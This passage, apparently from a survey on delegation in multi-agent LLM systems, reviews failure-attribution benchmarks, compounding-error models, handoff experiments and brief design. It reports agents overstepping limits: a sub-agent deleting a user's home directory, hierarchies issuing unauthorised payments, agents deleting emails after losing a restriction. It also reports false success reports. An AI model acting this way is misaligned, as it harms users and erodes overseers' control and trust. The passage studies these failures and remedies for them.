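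$$i^* = \min\{\, i : Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}$$

where $\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}$ is the run as it would have gone with step $i$ corrected, and $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method finds exactly this step. Agent accuracy only requires the right agent. That is easier, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, because one agent may take many steps.

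*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test of how well a model can find the mistake that made a run fail. It contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the agent and step at fault. In 126 of them, software had assembled the team of agents, and these runs average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built system and average about 52 steps. The original study tested three methods, in which the model received the whole trace at once, saw it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the mistake.

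The table compares these with two newer methods. The first four rows come from Liao and colleagues' comparison, and the fifth is their own method, EMFA. The last row comes from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026).

| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Whole trace at once | 60% | 16% | 48% | 5% |
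| One step at a time | 28% | 18% | 34% | 7% |
| Repeated halving | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 52% | 66% | 33% |

In short runs, the original methods were no better than chance at finding the step that caused the failure. The two newer methods, EMFA and CoLFA, follow the flow of information between steps. EMFA works back from the failure, separates steps that introduced an error from steps that only passed it on, and asks a model which correction would have prevented the failure. CoLFA links steps that are connected by a handoff or that share distinctive numbers or phrases, then shows the model those steps in detail with a short overview of the rest.

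Across all 184 runs, CoLFA now finds the exact step in 45% to 47% of cases and the right agent in 65% to 70%, depending on the model. EMFA is about as good, at 45% and 69%, even though it wasn't given the correct answers to the tasks and CoLFA was. Accuracy drops on longer traces. On LongRCA's 1,140 traces, which average 156 steps, CoLFA at best found the exact step in 24% of cases and came within five steps in 36%.

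A better model alone doesn't solve the problem. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole trace at once, it found the step in 40% of the short runs but only 3% of the long ones.

Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 long runs, a content filter at the model provider had stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written, yet 21 are labeled as the fault of an agent other than the orchestrator. A method can therefore score well on these runs by matching doubtful labels.

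Planting errors avoids part of this problem, because the researchers know where they put the fault. *Aegis* produced 9,533 traces this way, labelled with the faulty agent and the type of error. A developer would still want to know whether correcting the step a method picks out makes the task succeed. Neither EMFA nor CoLFA has been tested by rerunning tasks with that step corrected. Liao and colleagues had a model judge what would have happened, and Luo and colleagues leave the reruns to future work.

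## How failure rates change with depth

Each extra handoff in a chain is another chance to lose a requirement or accept a wrong result, but few researchers have measured how much each handoff adds to the failure rate. Most claims about depth come from formulas whose results depend on whether later agents repair mistakes and whether failures tend to occur together.

### Multiplying the odds

The usual calculation treats a chain as a series of $n$ steps that each succeed with the same probability $p$. The probability that all of them succeed is

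$$P(\text{all succeed}) = p^n$$

If each step succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.95$, a ten-step chain succeeds about 60% of the time. Small changes in $p$ have a large effect on this rate, which rises to about 90% at $p = 0.99$ and falls to about 35% at $p = 0.90$.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to delegation. If each hop loses 3% of what the user intended, a chain of five agents loses about 14% and a chain of ten loses about 26%. The 3% is assumed, so these totals illustrate how losses would compound and aren't estimates of actual losses.

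The formula makes four assumptions:

- Every step is equally likely to succeed, however long the chain is.
- A failure at one step doesn't make a failure at another step more or less likely.
- One failed step ruins the whole run.
- No later agent repairs an earlier mistake.

When these assumptions fail, the true success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Long chains do worse if agents become less reliable as their context grows, and better if failures cluster in certain jobs. Suppose half of all jobs are easy, with a 99% success rate at each step, and half are hard, with a 91% rate. The average is still 95% per step, but 48% of 20-step jobs succeed, compared with 36% under the formula, because most of the failures occur in jobs that would have failed anyway.

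### When later agents repair mistakes

A simple extension allows for repair. Suppose each hop introduces an error into a sound run with probability $q$, and repairs a faulty run with probability $r$. If $f_n$ is the share of runs that are faulty after $n$ hops, then

$$f_{n+1} = (1-r)\,f_n + q\,(1-f_n)$$

The share stops changing when as many runs become faulty as are repaired, which happens at

$$f^* = \frac{q}{q+r}$$

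The table shows the share of faulty runs when $q = 0.05$.

| Repair rate ($r$) | After 3 hops | After 10 hops | After 30 hops | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 40% | 79% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 27% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

If agents repair half of the faulty runs they receive, a chain of 30 hops fails only slightly more often than a chain of three. A low repair rate barely lowers the failure rate over three hops but lowers it much more over 30, so tests on short chains are a poor guide to the failure rates of long ones.

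Measured repair rates vary widely. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents corrected about a third of the claims they received, but they could see the original question. In OrchestraBench, the agent never recovered when its context contained wrong material.

The repair rate also depends on the kind of error. A worker may notice a misspelt street, but it can't restore a 5% limit that it never received. Suppose one error in five is permanent in this way, so that each hop has a 1% chance of adding one. These errors alone would affect about 10% of runs after ten hops and 26% after 30, and the share of affected runs would keep rising. The repair formula also doesn't cover actions that can't be undone, such as the billing agent sending invoices before the address is corrected.

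*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring about agents that make many tool calls in a row. It adds up the distortion in each response and proves that the total stays close to its expected value, with deviations that grow only with the square root of the number of calls. The paper concludes that errors build up linearly rather than exponentially, but the total could not have grown faster than linearly, because each response's distortion lies between 0 and 1.

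The proof also assumes that an early response has less and less influence on later ones. That may be true of a slightly inaccurate search result, but a missing requirement can matter just as much at the last step as at the first. In experiments with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Fan and colleagues found that fetching authoritative data again about every nine steps was enough to control the errors.

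### Testing the formula on chains of 20 tasks

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) checked the multiplication formula against real runs. They work at Postman, which makes tools for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange requests. Each task begins with a request that has failed, for example because an access token has expired. The agent must find out why, fix the problem and return a particular piece of data. Wan and colleagues gave agents these tasks singly and in chains of up to 20, all in the same simulated environment.

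GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks. The table compares its results on chains with what $0.949^n$ predicts.

| Tasks in the chain | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 59% | 75.0% |
| 15 | 46% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 35% | 72.7% |

The observed result for 20 tasks comes from only 11 environments, with five runs in each, so its 90% confidence interval is wide (45% to 91%). Even the lower end is above the prediction. The gap also appears across all 19 models. In the nine environments where at least one model passed the 20-task chain, the formula predicted a success rate of 41.4%, but the models achieved 74.4%.

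Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that they graded chains more leniently than single tasks. A chain passed if the agent completed the last task and any earlier ones that the grading depended on, so the agent could skip some of the others. Successful runs of 20-task chains typically used only 14 tool calls. The formula's assumption that one failed task fails the whole run therefore doesn't hold. GPT-5.5's score is what the formula would give for a chain of about six tasks.

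The other explanation is that success is correlated within a run, so a model that copes with the early tasks in an environment tends to cope with the later ones too. In those nine environments, 77% of failed runs left the system in the correct state and failed only because the final answer was wrong or missing. Nearly all of these runs were in two environments. The study can't show how much of the gap comes from correlation and how much from the grading.

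These results come from single agents that kept their whole history, so they don't show how handoffs affect failure rates. A sub-agent that starts from a brief has less in common with the agent before it, so success might carry over less well from one agent to the next.

### Experiments that add handoffs

Experiments that vary the number of handoffs are rare, and they use a sequence of agents instead of several layers of delegation. Liu's relay of notes tested whether agents could build up knowledge over eight attempts, not how often they completed a delegated job. Two other studies from 2026 come closer to measuring how depth affects failure. One lengthens the job, and the other splits the same job into smaller parts.

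Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, had gpt-oss-20b keep a running balance through 20, 50 or 100 transactions. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by an identifier, so the agent needed information from up to 12 steps back. Either a single agent processed everything, or a new agent took over after every five transactions, starting from a note of about 200 words with the balance, the sums still on hold and the last 12 transactions.

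Anchan and Sen predicted the chain's success with a version of the multiplication formula. If $\varepsilon(c)$ is the chance of failing a step with a context of length $c$, and $h$ is the cost of a handoff, then a chain with $H$ handoffs succeeds with probability

$$S \approx e^{-hH}\prod_t \bigl(1-\varepsilon(c_t)\bigr)$$

They estimated $\varepsilon$ from single-agent runs, and $h$ by comparing agents that kept their full history with agents that started from a note. The table shows the share of 100 ledgers completed without an error. It leaves out percentage fees because they depend on the current balance, so an earlier mistake automatically makes them wrong.

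| Transactions | Handoffs | One agent | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 9 | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 19 | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The formula works much better here than on APIFlow-Bench, probably because every scored step has to be right and fixing a mistake later earns no credit. The chain's success fell steeply as the job grew, but the single agent's fell faster. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. Each new agent in the chain started with a short context, which more than made up for what the handoffs lost.

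The estimated effect of a handoff was about 0.036, equivalent to a 3.5% chance of failure. At that rate, 19 handoffs alone would ruin about half the ledgers. But the confidence interval includes zero, so it is unclear whether the handoffs did any harm. Anchan and Sen chose their final prediction method after all the runs were complete. Writing the notes was also unusually easy, because the instructions specified exactly what the next agent would need.

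In that experiment, the number of handoffs and the length of the job rose together. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) instead kept the job the same and changed only the number of workers sharing it, using one, two, three or five. The job was to determine the value-added tax (VAT) on a cross-border sale in five parts: classify the goods, find the jurisdiction, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the seller or the buyer accounts for the tax. Ordinary software assigned the work and passed on the results as structured records.

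The table covers 40 invented cases, which each set-up handled five times. The two middle columns show where the wrong runs first went wrong.

| Workers | Accuracy | First error in the jurisdiction | First error in the final decision | Accuracy with a false record planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 23 of 56 | 33 of 56 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 83% | 0 of 34 | 19 of 34 | 34.5% |
| 3 | 83% | 7 of 34 | 17 of 34 | 34.5% |
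| 5 | 77% | 6 of 46 | 39 of 46 | 31% |

Splitting the job helped at first and then seemed to do harm. A single worker handling all five parts often got the jurisdiction wrong, whereas a team of five usually failed at the end, when the last worker had to combine the others' records. However, none of the main comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Santos estimates that confirming differences of this size would take about 90 cases.

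The results were clearer when Santos replaced one worker's record with a false one in the correct format. Accuracy fell by 32 percentage points with one worker and by 46 to 49 points with two or more. The system replaced the false record in about 78% of cases, but the new record could also be wrong, and other workers might already have used the false one. Repair rates therefore need to count restored results rather than replaced records. Forced timeouts did little or no lasting harm because the software detected them and tried again.

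Neither study has an orchestrator that briefs a planner, which then briefs a worker. No published experiment seems to have given the same job to two, three and four such layers, with models writing every brief and report.

### How many findings reach the top

Without such experiments, *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates the effect of depth by combining measurements from existing traces. Suppose a task produces $N$ findings that should reach the agent at the top. The paper assumes that an agent that receives $b$ findings keeps each one with probability $Cb^{-\delta}$, so each finding is more likely to be lost when the agent receives more of them. A single agent receives all $N$ findings and keeps $CN^{1-\delta}$ of them on average.

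With $k$ levels of agents, each agent receives only $b = N^{1/k}$ items, but every finding has to survive $k$ summaries. The expected number that reach the top is

$$N\,(Cb^{-\delta})^k = C^k N^{1-\delta}$$

because $b^k = N$. Each agent loses less from its smaller pile, but the losses occur at more levels, and these two effects cancel exactly. What remains is an extra factor of $C$ for every added level. Each added level also requires a brief, which the receiving agent interprets as intended with probability $\mu$. The full formula for the number of findings that reach the top, $Y$, is

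$$Y = C^k \mu^{k-1} N^{1-\delta}$$

He estimated the three constants from different data:

| Constant | What it describes | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | How quickly retention falls as the pile grows | 0.34 | 600 traces of agents doing web research |
| $C$ | The chance that an item arriving alone survives one summary | 0.571 | 550 searches that returned a single result |
| $\mu$ | The chance that a brief leads to the intended work | 0.939 | 1,012 traces from the MAST dataset |

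The value of $\mu$ means that about one brief in sixteen goes off target. Together, $C$ and $\mu$ imply that each extra level keeps about 54% of the findings that would otherwise arrive. Two levels keep 54% of the findings that a single agent would keep, three keep 29% and four keep 15%.

### The case for depth, and the weak points of the estimate

He argues that depth is still worthwhile because it protects the agent at the top. Sub-agents' contexts disappear when they finish, but the top agent's context lasts for the whole task, so an error there can affect everything that follows. If each item is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that the top agent receives no errors is

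$$(1-\varepsilon)^{N^{1/k}}$$

The table applies both formulas to 100 findings, with 2% of items wrong.

| Levels | Findings that reach the top | Chance that the top agent receives no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% |

He multiplies the two results and finds the depth with the highest product, which here is two levels. The best depth rises slowly, to three levels for 10,000 findings and four for a million. Depth can also save money, because each agent rereads a shorter context. He estimates that two levels deliver more findings than one for the same spending on jobs with more than about 400 findings.

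The argument that depth protects the top agent assumes that a summary is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. But a summary of ten findings has ten chances to include a false one. If sub-agents pass every error on, the top agent receives fewer items but the same errors. Depth protects it only as far as the sub-agents filter out errors, and in the experiments on error propagation they often didn't. The argument also counts any error at the top as a complete failure, which its author acknowledges is too harsh.

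The estimate of $C$ is based on whether an agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, so an irrelevant result that the agent rightly ignored counted as lost. Sub-agents write their reports for the orchestrator to use, so an orchestrator probably keeps more of a report than an agent keeps of an average search result. If $C$ were 0.9, three levels would keep 71% of a single agent's findings instead of 29%. A single value of $C$ is also unlikely to fit every model, since in Fiducia-bench one model lost most of the decisive facts and another lost very few.

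The figure of one brief in sixteen, from He, is uncertain too. The MAST labels show only whether a whole run contained misalignment between agents, so the rate per brief had to be inferred from how often runs with more handoffs received the label. The number of handoffs varied enough for this in only two of the five usable frameworks, and the relationship was clear in only one, Magentic. Failing runs also tend to loop and produce more handoffs, which inflates the estimated risk per handoff.

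MAST's misalignment category covers more than problems with briefs. Its most common failure mode, an agent whose action differs from its own reasoning, can happen without any brief. The estimate fell to about one brief in forty when He counted only two failure modes, task derailment and ignoring other agents' input.

Data from ordinary use can't yet test the model at greater depths. In one study of 7,244 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, only 7.8% used a sub-agent, and in none of them did sub-agents start sub-agents of their own.

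### The effect of layout and task

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared arrangements of agents at roughly constant depth in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving each arrangement the same total computing budget. They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not failure rates.

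The last column of the table compares actual failure rates, calculated from the average success rates.

| Layout | Error amplification in traces | Average success | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents whose answers are simply joined | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator, with some contact between sub-agents | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
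| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

A single agent failed 53% of the time, so no team could have failed even twice as often. Kim and colleagues report that teams failed 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Their measure of error amplification didn't significantly predict success once they controlled for other features of the teams.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the 17.2 and 4.4 with a theoretical limit. If $n$ agents make independent errors and nobody checks them, the group can fail at most $n$ times as often as one agent. A supervisor that catches a share $d$ of the errors lowers this limit to $n(1-d)$. The teams in Kim and colleagues' main comparison had at most four agents, so 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates in this sense and isn't evidence for or against the limit.

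The type of task mattered far more than the layout. On financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, an improvement of about 81%. One sub-agent could read company filings while others looked at news and the effects on operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. The team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, although finding the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The fixed budget also left each team member with less room to reason.

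On average across all six sets of tasks, teams did about as well as single agents. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, which was the study's most robust statistical result. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models score above 45% on many more tasks. Sourati and colleagues' results with more recent models fit this pattern, since orchestration helped weaker models but not the strongest ones.

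## Writing a better handoff, and when to avoid one

Developers can prevent some of these losses before the work starts, either by changing what one agent passes to the next or by not delegating at all. Researchers tested several such changes in 2026. Each addresses a particular loss, and most depend on a correct list of requirements.

### Checking actions against the user's own request

In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as an example of the problem it set out to measure. In its 600 office tasks, the user asks agents to do the preparation but reserves the final step, and nobody attacks or misleads the agents. In one task, agents check supplier payments and draft a batch for approval. They also have a tool that issues the payments,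 but the user has not yet authorized payment.

Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% for hierarchies of agents. MasDrift is also a rare test of depth. It ran the same tasks through two, three and four layers of agents, with models writing every brief. Reserved actions rose from 2.7% of tasks with two layers to 19.8% with four, while task completion rose by 4.6 percentage points. Deeper hierarchies also contained more agents, but networks of up to eight equal agents stayed below 1%, so the number of agents doesn't explain the rise.

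At every depth, more than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff. Extra layers mostly gave agents more opportunities to act after the restriction was lost. A stronger model at the top didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the restriction in 44.7% of runs when it led a team, compared with 1.2% for the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Teams made up only of Sol seldom did harm, because the workers held back even without the restriction. But when Sol led Nano workers, a common way to save money, hierarchies took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks.

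The obvious remedy is to send the user's request to every sub-agent. Xu and colleagues instead checked every action against it. Before the work starts, a separate model reads the request and the list of tools and writes one rule per tool, which software keeps outside the agents' messages. When an agent tries to use a tool, the system computes

$$v = \max(\rho, \zeta)$$

Here $\rho$ is 0 if the action is within the scope the user allowed, 1 if that is unclear, and 2 if it is outside. $\zeta$ is 0 if the request permits the action now, 1 if the user must approve it first, and 2 if it is forbidden. The system allows the action if $v = 0$, asks the user if $v = 1$, and blocks it if $v = 2$.

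The table compares this with passing the rules down the chain, where each agent could tighten a rule but not loosen it.

| | Check against the request | Rules passed down the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved actions | Fewer in all six model set-ups | None |
| Necessary actions blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Change in task completion | At most 4.5 points | Up to 36.3 points lower |
| Extra tokens | 7–19% | 16–42% |

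Agents that passed the rules down couldn't predict which tools later agents would need, so they withdrew too many permissions. The check against the request lowered completion by only 1.6 points overall, but the simulated user approved every confirmation in these runs. A real user might refuse or take hours to answer. The protected agents also had extra instructions about the policy, which may explain some of the improvement.

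### Keeping requirements out of the summary

A rule for each tool suits a ban on an action, such as "do not issue payments", better than an instruction about how the agent works, such as "do a trial run first". In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to both kinds of instruction when an agent summarises its own history, which is called compaction. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, adding "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30.

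Wang and colleagues' remedy uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which reads only the user's messages and copies any lasting restriction or preference into a separate list. The system attaches this list to every summary, and the model that writes the summary can't shorten it. Across three kinds of long session, ordinary summaries kept between 1% and 12% of these instructions, while the list kept between 90% and 95%. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The tests mostly used two-option questions to measure compliance, so 54% is barely better than guessing. Building the list took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. Telling the summarising model to watch for restrictions took less computation but worked less well, keeping under 40% of them in chat sessions.

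Instructions about how to work seem to need this protection most. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 requirements from 44 real coding sessions. Compaction lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer what the product should do from the existing code, but the code doesn't show that the user wanted a directory left untouched. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents crossed a limit in 87% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the summary kept it.

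These experiments concern one agent's history. A brief for another agent is also a shortened account, so a protected list would probably help there too, but this evidence doesn't show by how much. The list doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Their method only adds to the list, so a working system would need a way to remove instructions the user has withdrawn.

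### Repairing a message before it arrives

Agents also lose facts they discover during the work, and a list of the user's instructions can't contain them. *BRIDGE* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tracks which facts a task needs, which agent should supply each one and which should receive it. Before delivering a message, the software looks for facts that are missing, that went to the wrong agent, or that the recipient had but didn't use. It can ask the sender, fetch the fact or add it to the message. If the repair doesn't close the gap, it sends the original message unchanged.

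On a test of sharing information between agents, this raised success from 63% to 76% with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and from 69% to 78% with GPT-5.6-Terra. On a test of teamwork between roles, the gains were 11 and 5.5 points. The repairs used only about 2% to 5% more tokens in the cases Su and colleagues highlight.

Repairing every gap seemed to make things worse, lowering DeepSeek's success from 63% to 57%, although that drop could be due to chance. Most gaps are harmless, and an unnecessary question can distract an agent that was doing well. Su and colleagues therefore planted faults in practice runs, continued each run with and without a repair, and scored the repair:

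$$u = r_{\text{help}} - 0.25\,r_{\text{neutral}} - 2\,r_{\text{harm}} - 0.25\,c$$

The $r$ terms are the shares of runs that the repair helped, left unchanged or harmed, and $c$ is its cost, set to 1. The system makes a repair only if $u$ is positive, harm is rare and there are enough practice runs. With DeepSeek, adding a fact to the message helped in 48% of runs and harmed none, so $u = 0.48 - 0.13 - 0.25 = 0.10$. Asking the sender helped in only 15%, so $u$ was about $-0.31$. Under these settings the system wouldn't ask for a missing fact, although that is the natural response to an incomplete brief.

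Developers have to repeat the practice runs for each model, because one model's scores don't apply to another. The software also needs a list of the facts the task requires. If the 5% limit in the address example isn't on that list, the software won't detect that the planner left it out.

### What is done, owed and not to be repeated

An agent that takes over a task partway through can repeat steps already done or forget steps that remain. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. Its successor will pay the invoice again if it starts over, and will never send the receipt if it assumes the job is finished.

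In one system, a cheap model begins each task and a stronger one takes over. Before the stronger model proposes anything, the system writes a contract that lists the choices confirmed, the actions taken and the obligations still open. The stronger model can't edit the contract and has to plan all the remaining steps. Software then compares that plan with the contract before allowing any live change. The system counts an obligation as met only after a tool returns evidence that it was.

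The table shows results over five test sets, with GPT-5.4-mini handing over to GPT-5.5.

| Set-up | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 58.5% | $19 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 69.6% | $108 |
| Takeover without a contract | 58.9% | $69 |
| Takeover with a contract | 62.1% | $47 |
| Contract and full plan | 65.4% | $45 |
| Contract, full plan and check before acting | 70.8% | $39 |

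Without a contract, bringing in the stronger model cost an extra $50 and achieved almost nothing. The contract alone recovered about 3 points and cut the cost by a third, mainly because the successor had less to rediscover. The check before acting brought the largest single gain, 5.4 points.

An audit found that the contracts included 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks required. The user had implied the other six without naming them. Later checks stopped four of these cases, and the other two ended in false success reports. Deng and colleagues tested one handover between models of different strengths, so it is unclear how well such contracts would work across several layers of delegation.

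### Why a fixed format is not enough

A form can require an agent to fill in a field called "stop conditions", but a format check will accept "none" as readily as the 5% limit. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared free-text and structured briefs on 48 artificial tasks, in which an orchestrator passed requirements to two workers and to an agent that merged their results. With Qwen3-8B, the final decision broke a requirement in 62.5% of runs with free text and 56.2% with structured fields, a difference of only three runs.

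In another version, the orchestrator had to quote each requirement and restate it as a rule that software could test. Its lists contained 85% of the real requirements, but only 70% of the listed items were correct, mainly because it recorded preferences as binding requirements. An exact quotation confirms only that the words appear in the request, so it doesn't catch this mistake. Signing the list protects it from later changes but also preserves any mistakes already in it.

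Two somewhat larger models broke a requirement in only 3% and 8% of runs with structured fields, so how well the model reads the request seems to matter more than whether the handoff uses a form. A form can still help the writer remember what to include. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, compressed briefs with fixed fields weakened far fewer requirements than briefs compressed over several hops.

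### The address brief, rewritten

The planner's brief to the worker might originally have read:

> Correct the 1,200 customer addresses against the postal register. Take care with records under legal hold. Do a trial run first and log your changes.

A better version could read:

> The user's exact request was: "Correct our 1,200 customer addresses. Leave records under legal hold untouched. Stop and ask me if more than 5% fail to match the postal register. Do a trial run before changing anything. Send me a log of every change." I have saved the original addresses in originals.csv. Nobody has changed the database yet. You still need to do the trial run and the live run, and produce the log. Do not change any record under legal hold or overwrite originals.csv. If more than 60 addresses fail to match in the trial run, make no live changes until the user has decided what to do. You cannot contact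 the user, so end your run and send me the unmatched addresses. I will pass on the question. In your report, give the number of unmatched addresses, what you did with each one, anything you did not check, and where the log is.

The quotation lets the worker notice if the planner has misread the request, for example by miscalculating the 5% limit. The paragraph about unmatched addresses restores the stop status, the prerequisite, the owner and the fallback. The planner adds only facts it knows, because guessed details misled sub-agents in experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues.

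The new brief is several times longer, but the extra length matters little in a job with 1,200 records. Nobody has tested this combination. Quoting the whole request would be a mistake if it contained something the worker shouldn't know, such as an employee's medical appointment. Some requirements are safer outside the brief. For example, the database could block changes to records under legal hold, regardless of what the worker has read. The 5% limit is harder to turn into a MasDrift rule, because nobody knows whether it applies until the trial run is over.

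### One agent or several

Better briefs reduce the problems delegation causes, but researchers still disagree about when to delegate. Anchan and Sen review theoretical and experimental work on both sides. Among the sceptics, Tran and Kiela argue that a summary can't contain more information about a task than the material it came from. A single agent with all the material should therefore do at least as well with the same amount of reasoning, and in their tests on multi-step questions it did. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that asking one model several times and taking the most common answer beat six automated multi-agent frameworks on almost every test, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Agents working in parallel can also make incompatible choices even when they all follow their briefs. For example, one might shorten "Street" to "St" while another spells it out.

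Jwalapuram and colleagues also report one of the best results for delegation, on a task involving investors' transactions and long tables of prices. An expert designed a team with separate agents for each investor and ordinary software to coordinate them. This raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost about 16% more. GPT-4o barely improved, from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because it couldn't do even the smaller parts reliably. Meyerson and colleagues solved a million-step puzzle without an error by giving each step to a fresh model call. Each call received the complete state of the puzzle, so the handoffs lost almost no information.

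Other reasons to use several agents depend less on the length of the job. Parallel searches save time, as in Anthropic's research tool. A reviewer with a fresh context may be less likely to repeat the first agent's mistake, but Anchan and Sen treat this as a plausible hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

The theories conflict partly because they rest on different assumptions. Tran and Kiela assume that an agent uses a long context as well as it uses a short one, but they found that the ranking could reverse when they heavily corrupted the context. Anchan and Sen point out that much of the benefit comes from starting with a short context, which doesn't require a second agent. One agent could clear its context between customers or investors. But it would then have to rely on its own notes, so a single agent doesn't avoid handoff losses on jobs that outgrow its context.

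### When a split pays

Anchan and Sen's model gives a rule for choosing. Let $g(c) = -\ln(1-\varepsilon(c))$, which for small values is close to the chance $\varepsilon(c)$ of failing a step with a context of length $c$. Suppose a single agent would have context $c_t$ at step $t$, and a team would do the same step with a shorter context $c'_t$. With $H$ handoffs that each cost $h$, splitting the job pays when

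$$\sum_t \bigl[g(c_t) - g(c'_t)\bigr] > hH$$

The left side is the failure that shorter contexts prevent, and the right side is what the handoffs lose. If a longer context doesn't make the model less reliable, the left side is zero and splitting the task is never worthwhile.

The rule becomes simpler if $g$ rises by a constant $\lambda$ per token. Suppose every step adds $k$ tokens, and a new agent takes over after each step with a note of $s$ tokens. At step $t$, the single agent carries $k(t-1)-s$ more tokens than a fresh one. Averaged over all the steps after the first, the saving is $\lambda(kL/2 - s)$ for a job of $L$ steps. This exceeds $h$ when

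$$L > \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

In Anchan and Sen's illustration, each step adds 400 tokens and raises the chance of failure by about 0.2 percentage points, handoff notes are 300 tokens long, and each handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2%. The threshold is then 21.5 steps, so splitting the job helps from 22 steps onward. Handing over after every step is still wasteful. On a long job, the best number of steps per agent is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, or between four and five here. Halving the loss from each handoff would lower the threshold to about 12 steps, so a better brief can make delegation worthwhile on shorter jobs.

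For the ledger task, the model's estimated threshold was 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. The shortest ledger tested had 20, so the results support splitting long jobs but don't confirm where the threshold lies. The rule also leaves out time saved and actions that can't be undone, and it counts every handoff loss as equally serious.

Whether to split a job can also depend on what counts as a failure. In a separate test, gpt-oss-20b did arithmetic about as accurately after 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text as after 100. But it left out the required answer line in 25.5% of responses with the long text and in none with the short text. Most of the responses missing that line still had the right number. By the rule, a user who needs only the number has no reason to split the job, but a user whose software needs the answer line might. Repeating the instruction next to the question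 would probably be a simpler fix than adding a second agent, although Anchan and Sen didn't test it.

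## Checking delegated work

Even after giving a good brief, the planner has to decide whether to accept what the worker did. It can check the worker's report, the product of the work (such as a change log or a piece of code), or the resulting state of the world (in the address example, the customer database).

Checking the worker's report takes the least effort, but it can't reveal a mistake that the worker didn't notice. Examining the product can reveal such mistakes, but even a correct product may never reach the user, as when the coding agent pushed its changes to the wrong repository. Querying the database would show whether the corrections arrived, but not whether the worker did a trial run first, because the database looks the same either way. It also wouldn't show whether an agent had disclosed confidential details along the way, as one did in the contract dispute that Shekkizhar and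 colleagues describe.

### Why the checker needs the original request

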